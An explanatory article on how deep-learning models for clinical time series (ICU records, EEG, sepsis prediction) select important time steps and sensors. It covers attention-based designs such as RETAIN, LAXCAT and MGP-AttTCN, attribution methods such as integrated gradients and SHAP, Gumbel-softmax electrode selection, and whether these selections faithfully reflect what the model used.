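# Explaining clinical deep-learning predictions by selecting important time steps and sensors, and whether the selections are faithful

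## Clinical time series, the models that read them and the meaning of a faithful explanation

A clinical time series is a set of measurements taken from one patient over time, such as heart rate and blood pressure from a bedside monitor, laboratory values from blood samples, or electrical signals from electrodes on the scalp. For about a decade, researchers have trained deep neural networks to predict from such data whether a patient will die, develop sepsis or have organ failure. A network usually outputs a probability, which it calculates using too many learned numbers for a clinician to follow. Some methods therefore select the hours and measurements that they mark as important to the prediction. For example, a display might show a 70% risk of death and shade the blood pressure readings between the tenth and fourteenth hours.

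A selection is faithful if it matches the time steps and sensors the model used to reach its output. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the selection looks sensible to a doctor or whether seeing it improves patient care.

### The record as a grid

The input can be pictured as a table with one row for each sensor channel (one measured variable followed over time) and one column for each time step. In *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series*, Kuznetsova, Pace and colleagues (2023) write an intensive care stay as $X = [x_1, \dots, x_T]$, where $T$ is the number of time steps and each $x_t$ holds the values of $d$ variables at step $t$. A selection is a set of cells in this table. Some methods select whole time windows, which are runs of consecutive steps treated as one unit.

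Hospital records do not arrive in that shape. For PhysioNet's *Predicting Mortality of ICU Patients* (2012), a public competition, the organisers assembled the first 48 hours of 12,000 intensive-care stays, with up to 37 variables measured over time. One of PhysioNet's files belongs to a woman of 65 in a cardiac surgery recovery unit. Her heart rate appears every five minutes for most of the fourth hour and roughly once an hour after that. Staff measured creatinine, a marker of kidney function, three times in two days. They measured lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, once, and troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle, never. Averaging the readings within each hour gives the following grid for part of her first morning, with hour 1 running from 1:00 to 1:59 after admission:

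| Channel | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (per minute) | – | 88 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 63 | 88 |
| Temperature (°C) | – | 33.6 | 34.6 | – | – | 36.9 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | – | – | – | 0.4 | – | – |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 4.4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Troponin (μg/L) | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The 80.5 in hour 3 replaces eleven readings between 65 and 94, so the grid loses some detail. It can also preserve errors. In another PhysioNet file, a 53-year-old man has a mean arterial pressure of 251 at a moment when his systolic pressure, the peak of each beat, is 121. The mean cannot exceed the peak, so the 251 must be an artefact.

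Most networks need a number in every cell. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016) describes a common way to fill the gaps, called forward-filling. Each missing cell gets the last measured value, or the median from the training data if there is no earlier measurement. The woman's lactate row would then hold one median, one measurement and 46 copies of that measurement. A selection that marked her lactate at hour 30 would be marking a value copied from a blood sample at hour 1.

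This is less of a problem for EEG (brain activity, one channel per electrode) and gait recordings (force or motion sensors on the feet or body), because a device samples every channel at a fixed rate.

### Tasks, datasets and scores

The 2012 PhysioNet task was to predict death in hospital. Two larger databases come from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) covers more than forty thousand critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012, and *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) covers 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. Kuznetsova and colleagues used HiRID, a Swiss intensive-care dataset, to predict circulatory or respiratory failure within the next 12 hours, death, and the remaining length of stay. On MIMIC-III they also repeatedly predicted decompensation, meaning death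 within 24 hours, throughout the stay. The usual task with EEG and gait data is classification, such as deciding whether a recording contains a seizure or whether a person's walk shows a movement disorder.

*Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, six hours ahead. It contains hourly records of 40,336 patients with 40 variables. The sepsis label requires both a two-point worsening in a score of organ function and clinical suspicion of infection. Suspicion is inferred from orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, so a model that does well on this task is partly predicting what doctors will do.

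Nearly all of these experiments report AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision (the share of alarms that are correct) as the alarm threshold falls and the model catches more of the true cases. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of patients who have the outcome, which is near zero for a rare condition. A model can rank patients well even though most of its alarms would be false. For example, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a network for predicting diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of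 acid in the blood, with an AUROC of 0.86 and an AUPRC of 0.08.

### Recurrent networks, attention and transformers

A recurrent network works through the record one time step at a time and carries a memory forward. The most common version is the LSTM (long short-term memory). At each step it computes candidate new content $g_t$ from the current measurements and its own previous output, and then updates the memory $s_t$ and the output $h_t$:

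$$s_t = f_t \odot s_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(s_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-wise multiplication. The learned gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ take values between 0 and 1 and set how much old memory is kept, how much new content is added and how much of the updated memory is output. These gates regulate the memory and do not select sensor channels. A final layer turns the last output into a probability. By then the lactate value from hour 1 has gone through dozens of updates and mixed with the other inputs, so no single number in the network shows how much it contributed to that probability.

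Attention supplies numbers that look like such shares. The network computes a score $e_j$ for each element $j$, for instance each hour, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then bases its prediction on $c$, the weighted sum of the content vectors $v_j$. An hour's contribution to the output therefore depends on its content as well as its weight.

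Each layer of a transformer computes attention weights between every time step and the others, so hour 40 can draw on hour 2 directly, without a step-by-step memory. A transformer with several layers has many sets of weights, and using them as an explanation requires choosing how to combine them. Some models are hybrids, such as the recurrent network to which Fan and colleagues added an attention layer.

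### What an empty cell can reveal

Some gaps in the grid appear because its time windows are shorter than the interval between measurements. *Missingness as Stability* (2019) notes that if a laboratory runs a test every 24 hours and the analyst divides the record into four-hour windows, most windows will be blank.

Other gaps occur because staff chose not to run a test. They order tests when they suspect a problem and repeat them when they are worried about the patient, so the pattern of recorded and missing values partly reflects their judgement.

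Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how strong these traces are in all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, the presence of an order, whatever the result, was significantly associated with survival three years later. Test data improved on a prediction from age, sex and race for 174 tests, and for 118 of these the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. Timing is informative because doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who are well. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm.

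Neural networks can use the pattern of missing values to make predictions. Lipton and colleagues trained LSTMs to recognise 128 diagnoses in 10,401 stays at a children's intensive care unit. Their best model received the measurements plus indicators of whether each value was measured or filled in, and reached an average AUROC of 0.825. An LSTM that received only the indicators reached 0.783. *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* (2022) reports a similarly small gap for predicting ventilation on MIMIC-III, where most variables lack over 90% of their values.

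*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap. The study filled every empty cell and withheld the indicators of which tests doctors had ordered. A model given only the number and spacing of measurements scored 0.649, against 0.734 for the full transformer. Leaving out the indicators may not remove the signal, however, because a network can learn to recognise forward-filled values by their exact repetition, as Lipton and colleagues note. When a display shades a laboratory value, the network may therefore have used the number itself or the fact that someone chose to measure it.

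### What the model used, what the data hold and what causes the illness

A highlighted input may show only what one trained model relies on, though people easily take it as evidence about the disease. In the cancer study, Lübberstedt and colleagues blanked out one input at a time in the finished model and found that age was among the inputs whose loss most damaged predictions of cardiovascular disease. Yet when they trained a new model without age, the median AUROC across diagnoses hardly changed, which suggests that age added little information the other inputs lacked. The comparison is loose because that median covers more than heart disease, but their explanation is convincing. Laboratories calculate estimated kidney filtration from creatinine and age, so a new model can recover much of the missing information from that estimate.

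Neither experiment tests whether an input causes the outcome. A raised white cell count helps predict the course of a bacterial infection, but the bacteria cause the illness. The hour of a blood test can also help predict an outcome without affecting the patient's health. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a case in which researchers confused association with cause. They attributed a daily rhythm in the glucose of critically ill patients to the body's internal clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more intensive sampling of sicker patients.

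An explanation of one prediction also differs from a fixed choice of sensors. Before any training, Lübberstedt and colleagues cut 272 laboratory tests to 39 for every patient. Such a choice can save money or spare a patient some electrodes, and it guarantees that the model does not use the discarded channels. It does not show which of the remaining channels raised a given patient's predicted risk on a given day. Explanations of individual predictions can select temperature for one patient and lactate for another, and the selection may change from hour to hour.

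### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. The paper is about language models, but researchers working on clinical models need the same distinction.

Suppose a mortality model relies on the hour at which doctors order a white cell count, and hardly at all on the result. It assigns a high risk to a patient with a raised count at 4 am, and the display highlights the raised count. Doctors would find this selection plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model would have given almost the same risk for a normal count. For another patient, whose 4 am count is normal, the display highlights the time of the order. A doctor may well mistake this for a malfunction, but the selection is faithful.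 It is also more useful for checking the model, because it reveals a dependence on hospital routine that could make predictions unreliable when the routine changes.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also warn against judging faithfulness by how well users perform. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Selected time steps or sensors could likewise help clinicians without being faithful to the model.

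Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model, task or type of patient, because every explanation simplifies the model and will therefore fail on some input. Researchers cannot directly observe a model's reasoning to check an explanation against it, so they rely on proxies. Comprehensiveness, for example, measures how the prediction changes when researchers remove the highlighted inputs, and sufficiency measures how it changes when they keep only those inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

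### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Attention weights come from inside the model. Two other families of methods assign a contribution to every input of a trained model, whether or not it uses attention, and often serve as baselines.

Gradient methods start from the slope of the output: how much would the risk change if this input changed slightly? The slope alone can mislead, because a risk already close to 100% barely responds to anything, including the measurement that drove it there. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline record $x^0$ to the patient's actual record $x$. For input $i$ and model $F$:

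$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x^0 + \alpha(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The contributions add up to $F(x) - F(x^0)$, the difference between the model's outputs for the patient and the baseline. A computer approximates the integral with a limited number of steps; Fan and colleagues used 50. The analyst has to choose the baseline, and the contributions can differ depending on whether it is an all-zero record, an average patient or the same patient an hour earlier.

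Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are inputs. Suppose a model gives a risk of 10% with neither lactate nor blood pressure available, 20% with either one alone, and 50% with both. Lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 20, and blood pressure gets the same. Together they account for the full rise of 40 points. In general, with $F$ now standing for the set of all inputs and $f_S$ for the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, the value of input $i$ is

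$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f_S(x_S)\big]$$

The number of subsets doubles with each added input, and an hourly grid of 37 channels over 48 hours has 1,776 cells. SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley methods, therefore relies on approximations. One version, KernelSHAP, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for a sample of subsets. LIME, an older method, does much the same but weights the samples differently. Even with this approximation, Fan and colleagues estimated that KernelSHAP would take 300 hours to explain the 137,778 predictions in their mortality dataset.

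## Attention weights over time steps and sensors

Integrated gradients and Shapley values require extra calculations on a trained model, whereas the network computes attention weights as part of every prediction. How much these weights explain depends on what they multiply. If a recurrent network puts a weight of 0.6 on its memory at hour 30, for example, that weight can't be attributed to hour 30 alone, because the memory also contains information from earlier hours. Designers of attention models for patient records have therefore tried to keep the weighted content close to the original measurements.

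### RETAIN: visit weights and variable contributions

In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) described a network that predicts heart failure from a patient's earlier visits to a doctor. They trained it on records from Sutter Health, an American health system, for 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. The time steps are visits, and the variables are 615 groups of diagnosis, medication and procedure codes. Each visit $x_j$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which of these groups staff recorded.

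The network first multiplies each visit by a learned matrix to get a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding: $v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$. Because this step is linear, each code adds its own column of the matrix to the embedding, which makes it possible to trace the code's contribution later.

Two recurrent networks then process the embeddings, starting from the latest visit and working backwards. The first produces a score for each visit, which softmax turns into a visit weight $\alpha_j$. The second produces a list of numbers $\beta_j$ for each visit, all between −1 and 1, which rescale the entries of the embedding one by one. The model adds up the weighted visits, and a final layer converts the sum into a probability:

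$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(Wc + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned, and the function $\sigma$ maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. The recurrent network processes the visits backwards so that the first visit's score can change whenever the patient comes in again. In a forward pass, the first visit would get the same score at every later prediction, because the network would have processed no other visits by then.

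Recurrence enters only through the weights. Once these are known, the rest of the calculation up to $\sigma$ is linear, and the score splits exactly into one term for each variable $k$ at each visit $j$:

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W\big(\beta_j \odot W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\, x_{j,k}$$

$W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the matrix column for variable $k$. All the terms and the constant $b$ sum to the score that $\sigma$ converts into the predicted risk.

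Choi and colleagues use these contributions, rather than the weights alone, to explain which variables mattered. They identify influential visits by the largest $\alpha_j$, and warn that this shows which visit mattered "but not why". For example, if two visits have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the rest of the formula comes to 0.1 for a code in the first visit and −2 for a code in the second, the contributions are 0.07 and −0.6. The visit weights don't show that the code in the second visit has the larger effect, or that it lowers the risk.

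The numbers in $\beta_j$ are no easier to interpret directly. Choi and colleagues call them variable-level attention, but they apply to entries of the embedding, and each entry mixes many codes. Unlike the usual attention weights, they can also be negative and need not add up to one.

Choi and colleagues hold $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed when they calculate contributions, although both depend on the patient's codes. A code can therefore affect the prediction both through its own term and by changing the weights on other terms. $\omega$ measures only the first effect, so it is not the amount by which deleting the code would lower the risk. For example, the model gave a 24.7% risk of heart failure to a patient whose early visits concerned skin problems and whose later ones concerned heart rhythm, valve and artery disease. When the researchers added two drugs that treat rhythm disorders, the risk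 fell to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions of their own, and the contributions of the valve and rhythm codes in the last visit also shrank.

Choi and colleagues also entered the same patient's visits in reverse order, and the predicted risk dropped to 9.0%. The embeddings and the final layer don't depend on the order of visits, so the whole change must have come through the attention weights.

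### LAXCAT: one weight for each sensor in each time window

Hsieh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Multivariate Time Series Classification*, worked with densely sampled signals such as EEG. A single EEG sample is mostly noise, and healthy recordings also contain isolated spikes that resemble those of a seizure. A seizure differs in its pattern over a longer stretch, so their network, LAXCAT, assigns weights to time windows.

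The model first applies a convolution to each channel. A convolution slides a short set of learned numbers, called a filter, along the signal and measures how closely each stretch matches it. Using several filters gives a short vector $c_{i,t}$ that describes channel $i$ in window $t$. Each channel has its own filters, so signals from different electrodes are not yet mixed. The seizure data came from 23 electrodes, each sampled 256 times a second for four seconds. Hsieh and colleagues tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 samples (a sixteenth to a quarter of a second), with each window overlapping the next by half.

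A small network then compares the channels within a window and gives each a weight $a_{i,t}$. A second network gives each window a weight $b_t$. Both use softmax, so the channel weights add up to one within each window and the window weights add up to one across the recording:

$$h_t = \sum_i a_{i,t}\, c_{i,t}, \qquad z = \sum_t b_t\, h_t, \qquad \text{joint}_{i,t} = a_{i,t}\, b_t$$

A final classifier predicts seizure or no seizure from the summary $z$ alone. The joint weight is the importance score a user would see for one channel in one window.

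In a small example with two channels and two windows, window 1 has a temporal weight of 0.2 and window 2 has 0.8. In window 1, heart rate and blood pressure each have a weight of 0.5. In window 2, heart rate has a weight of 0.75 and blood pressure has 0.25.

| Channel | Window 1 | Window 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 |
| Blood pressure | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 |

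The four joint weights sum to one, and a display based on them would mark heart rate in window 2 as the most important input. Blood pressure also appears more important in window 2 than in window 1, even though its share within the window has halved, because window 2's larger weight more than offsets the smaller share.

The joint weights are the coefficients in the sum that produces $z$, which here is 0.10 of each vector from window 1, plus 0.60 of the second heart rate vector and 0.20 of the second blood pressure vector. They do not include the content of those vectors, so 0.60 is not heart rate's contribution to the risk. They also have no sign, so the table would be the same whether heart rate in window 2 raised or lowered the risk. RETAIN's formula avoids both problems because everything after its weights is linear, whereas LAXCAT's vectors go into another neural network. Hsieh and colleagues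 compared the joint weights with knowledge of the brain and with artificial data in which they had planted the informative interval, but they did not derive contributions.

### MGP-AttTCN: evidence for and against sepsis

Rosnati and Fortuin (2021) built MGP-AttTCN, a sepsis model in which an input can count for or against the diagnosis. They trained it on MIMIC-III data, using 24 vital signs and laboratory values, plus age, gender and the first intensive care department.

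The first part of the model fills the grid. A multitask Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing curves through scattered points, estimates every variable at every hour from that variable's measurements and its correlations with the other variables. It gives a range of plausible values for each cell, from which the model draws several samples. The second part calculates the attention weights using temporal convolutional networks, which are stacks of convolutions that use only current and earlier hours.

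There are two sets of weights, one for sepsis (+) and one for no sepsis (−). Each set has a weight $\alpha_j$ for every hour and a weight $\beta_{j,m}$ for every variable $m$ at that hour, and none of them is negative. The model multiplies them by the filled-in values $y_{j,m}$ and adds up the results:

$$s^{+} = \sum_{j,m} \alpha^{+}_j \beta^{+}_{j,m}\, y_{j,m}, \qquad s^{-} = \sum_{j,m} \alpha^{-}_j \beta^{-}_{j,m}\, y_{j,m}$$

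Softmax turns the two scores into probabilities, which depend only on the difference between them:

$$s^{+} - s^{-} = \sum_{j,m} \big(\alpha^{+}_j \beta^{+}_{j,m} - \alpha^{-}_j \beta^{-}_{j,m}\big)\, y_{j,m}$$

The part in brackets acts as a signed weight. In Rosnati and Fortuin's displays, yellow marks weights that favour sepsis and blue marks weights that count against it. The weights apply directly to the values, without an embedding in between, which Rosnati and Fortuin consider an advantage over RETAIN.

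The sign of a weight alone still doesn't show whether a measurement raises or lowers the sepsis score. Rosnati and Fortuin standardise each variable by subtracting its average in the training data, so below-average values are negative, and a negative weight on a negative value raises the score. An exactly average value contributes nothing, whatever its weight.

In Rosnati and Fortuin's example, one patient had a high heart rate with yellow weights and a low prothrombin time, meaning fast clotting, with blue (negative) weights. They interpret the blue weights as evidence against sepsis, which makes medical sense because sepsis tends to lengthen clotting time. But if the patient's prothrombin values were below the training average, the negative weights would have pushed the score towards sepsis. Multiplying each weight by its value shows the direction of the push, and the same figure plots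 those products. A clinician who saw the figure judged the weights plausible.

The low prothrombin values were not measured either. The Gaussian process inferred them from the other variables, so the blue cells partly reflect measurements in other rows of the grid.

### Gradient-weighted attention in transformers

Each transformer layer usually has several heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights, so an explanation has to combine weights across heads and layers. One option is to use only the last layer. Another, called attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

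Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout uses only the attention weights and so gives the same result for every possible output. If a transformer had separate outputs for death and survival, rollout would highlight the same hours as reasons for both. It also does not distinguish inputs that support an output from inputs that count against it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of explanation methods for images, cautions that an element can receive high attention without mattering to the predicted class.

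The remedy is to combine each weight with its gradient, the slope of the chosen output with respect to that weight. The simpler of two versions comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For each layer, with attention weights $A$ and output $y$, it calculates

$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A} \odot A\right)^{+}$$

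The plus sign means that negative products become zero. Suppose one head gives three hours weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the gradients are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.05, −0.12 and 0.12, so the scores are 0.05, 0 and 0.12. Gradient-weighted attention therefore ranks the third hour highest, although the first hour has the largest raw weight.

The method then combines the layers. It keeps a table $R$ that records how much each element depends on each of the others. At the start every element depends only on itself, so $R$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each layer updates it:

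$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

This captures indirect routes. If the first layer passes information from hour 2 to hour 40 with a score of 0.5, and the second passes information from hour 40 to the final prediction with a score of 0.4, then hour 2 gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through that route, plus anything it passes on directly. Reading only the last layer's weights would credit the full 0.4 to hour 40.

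The 2020 version multiplies the gradient by a relevance score instead of the attention weight. It traces this score back from the output through every layer. Fan and colleagues cite the 2020 paper in their benchmark on hospital records, but PyHealth, the software library through which they released their code, documents the simpler 2021 rule.

Many clinical risk models output only the risk. For these models, the method highlights what raised the predicted risk but leaves out what lowered it, because it discards negative products. This happens even for a patient whose predicted risk is low. RETAIN and MGP-AttTCN can show both. The method also gives one score to each element that the transformer processes, so it can score a single diagnosis code or measurement only if that item is its own element. If each element is a whole hour of measurements, the method can select hours but cannot separate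 the sensors within them.

### The case for attention, and what it costs

The developers' case is that attention provides an explanation without a separate explainer, adds little computation and does not make predictions worse.

The evidence mostly supports the first two points. RETAIN processed the test set in 0.63 seconds, against 0.57 for an ordinary recurrent network. It took longer to train because it needed about 30 passes through the data, while the ordinary network needed about 10. On the seizure data, LAXCAT took 4.5 seconds per training iteration and an LSTM took 4. Two earlier attention networks, DARNN and IMV-LSTM, took 430 seconds because they assign weights to each of 1,025 time points instead of to windows. Gradient-weighted attention requires some computation after the prediction, but Fan and colleagues found it about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

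The attention models matched or beat the alternatives on accuracy in the papers that introduced them, but later comparisons are less favourable. Fan and colleagues compared StageNet, a recurrent network for health records, with their own version with an added attention layer. In *GARLIC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained RETAIN on the PhysioNet intensive care benchmarks as a baseline for their own model.

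| Source | Model with attention | Task and measure | With attention | Comparison without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | RETAIN | Heart failure, AUROC | 0.871 | 0.871 (recurrent network) |
| Hsieh and colleagues | LAXCAT | Seizure, accuracy | 76.6% | 70.2% (LSTM) |
| Hsieh and colleagues | LAXCAT | Left or right hand movement, accuracy | 87.2% | 75.3% (LSTM) |
| Rosnati and Fortuin | MGP-AttTCN | Sepsis five hours ahead, AUROC | 0.660 | 0.635 (MGP-TCN) |
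| Fan and colleagues | StageNet plus attention | Death, AUROC | 0.944 | 0.958 (StageNet) |
| Wang and colleagues | RETAIN | Sepsis, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.881 to 0.892 (three recurrent networks) |

For the seizure task, Hsieh and colleagues tested on only about 41 recordings (15% of 272), so LAXCAT's advantage over the LSTM amounts to two or three recordings per test. LAXCAT also differs from an LSTM in more than attention. To isolate the effect of attention, Hsieh and colleagues replaced the attention weights with plain averages, but they reported this comparison only for predicting air pollution in Beijing, where attention raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.7%.

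Fan and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison, because their two networks differ only in the attention layer. They conclude that the layer does not harm performance. That is reasonable for length of stay, where accuracy went from 58.6% to 58.2%, and for death, where AUPRC rose slightly while AUROC fell, but it is harder to defend for diabetic ketoacidosis. There, AUROC fell from 0.860 to 0.845, and the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, dropped from 0.17 to 0.06.

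In tests by Wang and colleagues, RETAIN scored 0.831 on the 2012 mortality data, within the range of the simple recurrent networks, but trailed them by ten points or more on sepsis. Choi and colleagues' claim of equal accuracy therefore does not carry over to bedside data. They designed RETAIN for lists of codes from doctor's visits, so a poor result on irregular hourly measurements does not contradict their own results.

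Rosnati and Fortuin also removed parts of their model. With the sepsis labels they consider most realistic, leaving out the hour weights made no significant difference to performance. They keep the weights to help with interpretation. The result supports the claim that the weights don't reduce accuracy, but it also means that good predictions are not evidence that the model has learned which hours matter.

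### Designs from 2025 and 2026

RETAIN is now used mostly as a baseline, but newer models still use the ideas behind all three designs. *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi, 2026) predicts death from MIMIC-III records and keeps RETAIN's two levels of weights, one for visits and one for diseases. It adds the actual time between visits, which the main version of RETAIN ignored, and represents diseases using SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary that records how conditions are related. Wang and colleagues' GARLIC model multiplies sensor weights by time weights, as LAXCAT did.

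Another approach, used in *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series* (2025), is to learn groups of variables and weight each group over the hours before an event. In three randomly chosen cases, the highest weight went to a group that included heart rate, breathing rate and lactate. A short list of groups is easier to understand than dozens of channels, but a group's weight does not show which of its variables mattered. One group seemed to represent respiratory distress but also contained a clotting factor with no obvious connection to it.

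The signed scores of MGP-AttTCN have a successor in Ou and Li (2026), in *SepsisLens*. Their model processes the history of each of 31 variables separately and combines them only at the end. For each variable $v$ it calculates a score $a_v$, which can be positive or negative, and a gate $g_v$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the score to let through. The products add up to the risk score, together with a correction $\rho$ that the model calculates from the average of all the variables:

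$$\text{score} = \sum_v g_v\, a_v + \lambda \rho$$

The number $\lambda$ scales the correction. The model also sums the products within six groups based on organ systems, so a clinician can see, for example, how much the kidney measurements contributed. It reached an AUROC of 0.939 for sepsis within six hours on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.909 for a transformer with more than four times as many parameters.

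Each product $g_v a_v$ is a real contribution to the score, unlike LAXCAT's joint weights. The correction is not assigned to any variable, so the larger it is for a given patient, the less of the risk the display explains. Lactate's contribution may also reflect more than the lactate value, because the model receives the time since the last measurement and whether staff have measured the variable at all. Each contribution summarises a variable's whole history up to the prediction, so it can show which sensor mattered but not which hours.

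## Pruning sensors and time steps with learned gates and fitted masks

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every hour and every sensor in an attention model can contribute to the prediction. Pruning methods try to remove some inputs altogether. Some train gates together with the model, and others fit a mask to a model that is already trained.

Pruning a network's inputs selects time steps or sensors. Engineers also use "pruning" to mean deleting connections inside a network to make it smaller and faster, but this does not select measurements, because a network that has lost half its connections can still take input from every sensor.

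### Training a yes-or-no choice

A network learns by repeatedly adjusting its numbers in small steps to reduce its error. The training software chooses the direction of each step from the gradient, which is how much the error would change if that number changed slightly. This doesn't work for an on/off choice, such as keeping a channel only if its score is above 0.5. Raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to move the score. Researchers can't try every combination either, because there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 electrodes from 128, and each would require training a new network.

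The Gumbel-softmax relaxation gets around this by starting with a soft mixture of channels and gradually hardening it into a choice. Strypsteen and Bertrand (2021), in *End-to-end learnable EEG channel selection for deep neural networks with Gumbel-softmax*, apply it to electrodes. Each channel $n$ has a learned positive number $\alpha_n$, and its share of the total is the probability of choosing that channel. During training, the network adds random noise $G_n$ to the logarithm of each number, divides by a temperature $\beta$ and applies softmax:

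$$w_n = \frac{\exp\big((\log \alpha_n + G_n)/\beta\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \alpha_j + G_j)/\beta\big)}$$

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, so choosing the channel with the highest noisy score is equivalent to drawing a channel at random with the right probabilities. Softmax replaces this choice with a smooth function that has useful gradients.

For example, suppose three channels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise happens to be 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3. The weights then depend on the temperature as follows:

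| Temperature | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 10, the network receives a nearly even blend, so training can adjust the scores of all three channels. At 0.1, it receives almost only channel B, because the noise put B ahead in this draw even though channel A has the highest probability. Such draws expose the network to different channels before the selection settles on one.

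### One set of electrodes for every recording

Strypsteen and Bertrand want to replace the bulky EEG cap with a few small wireless sensors, so they need one set of electrodes that works for everybody. To choose $K$ channels, they put a layer of $K$ selection units in front of an existing network. Each unit has its own $\alpha$ values and passes on a weighted blend of the channels. The temperature falls from 10 to 0.1 during training. After training, they turn off the noise, and each unit passes on only the channel with its highest $\alpha$.

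Because the units choose independently, two of them can settle on the same electrode and waste a place. Strypsteen and Bertrand therefore add a penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_n \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k p_{nk} - \tau\Big)$$

Here $p_{nk}$ is the probability that unit $k$ selects channel $n$. If three units select the same electrode with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the sum is 1.8. The threshold $\tau$ starts at 3, so there is no penalty early in training. By the end $\tau$ is 1.1, and the excess of 0.7 is added to the training loss. Without the penalty, duplicates began to appear when the layer selected 10 of 128 electrodes and were common from 15 upwards. From about 25, they also reduced accuracy.

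Strypsteen and Bertrand tested the layer on two tasks. In the first, 14 people moved their left hand, right hand or feet, or rested, and the network had to identify which of the four they were doing. The movements were real, whereas many similar studies use imagined ones. Eight electrodes came within about 5% of the best accuracy. In the second, 48 people listened to audiobooks, and the network had to identify which of two speech signals had produced a stretch of EEG. Ten of the 64 electrodes gave almost the same accuracy as the full set.

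The layer usually matched or beat an established selection method designed for each task. One exception was the listening task with a single electrode, where testing the electrodes one by one worked better. The layer mostly chose electrodes near the motor cortex for movement and near the auditory cortex for listening, which is plausible. In the listening task the older method favoured much the same areas, so Strypsteen and Bertrand attribute the layer's gain to choosing electrodes that work well together.

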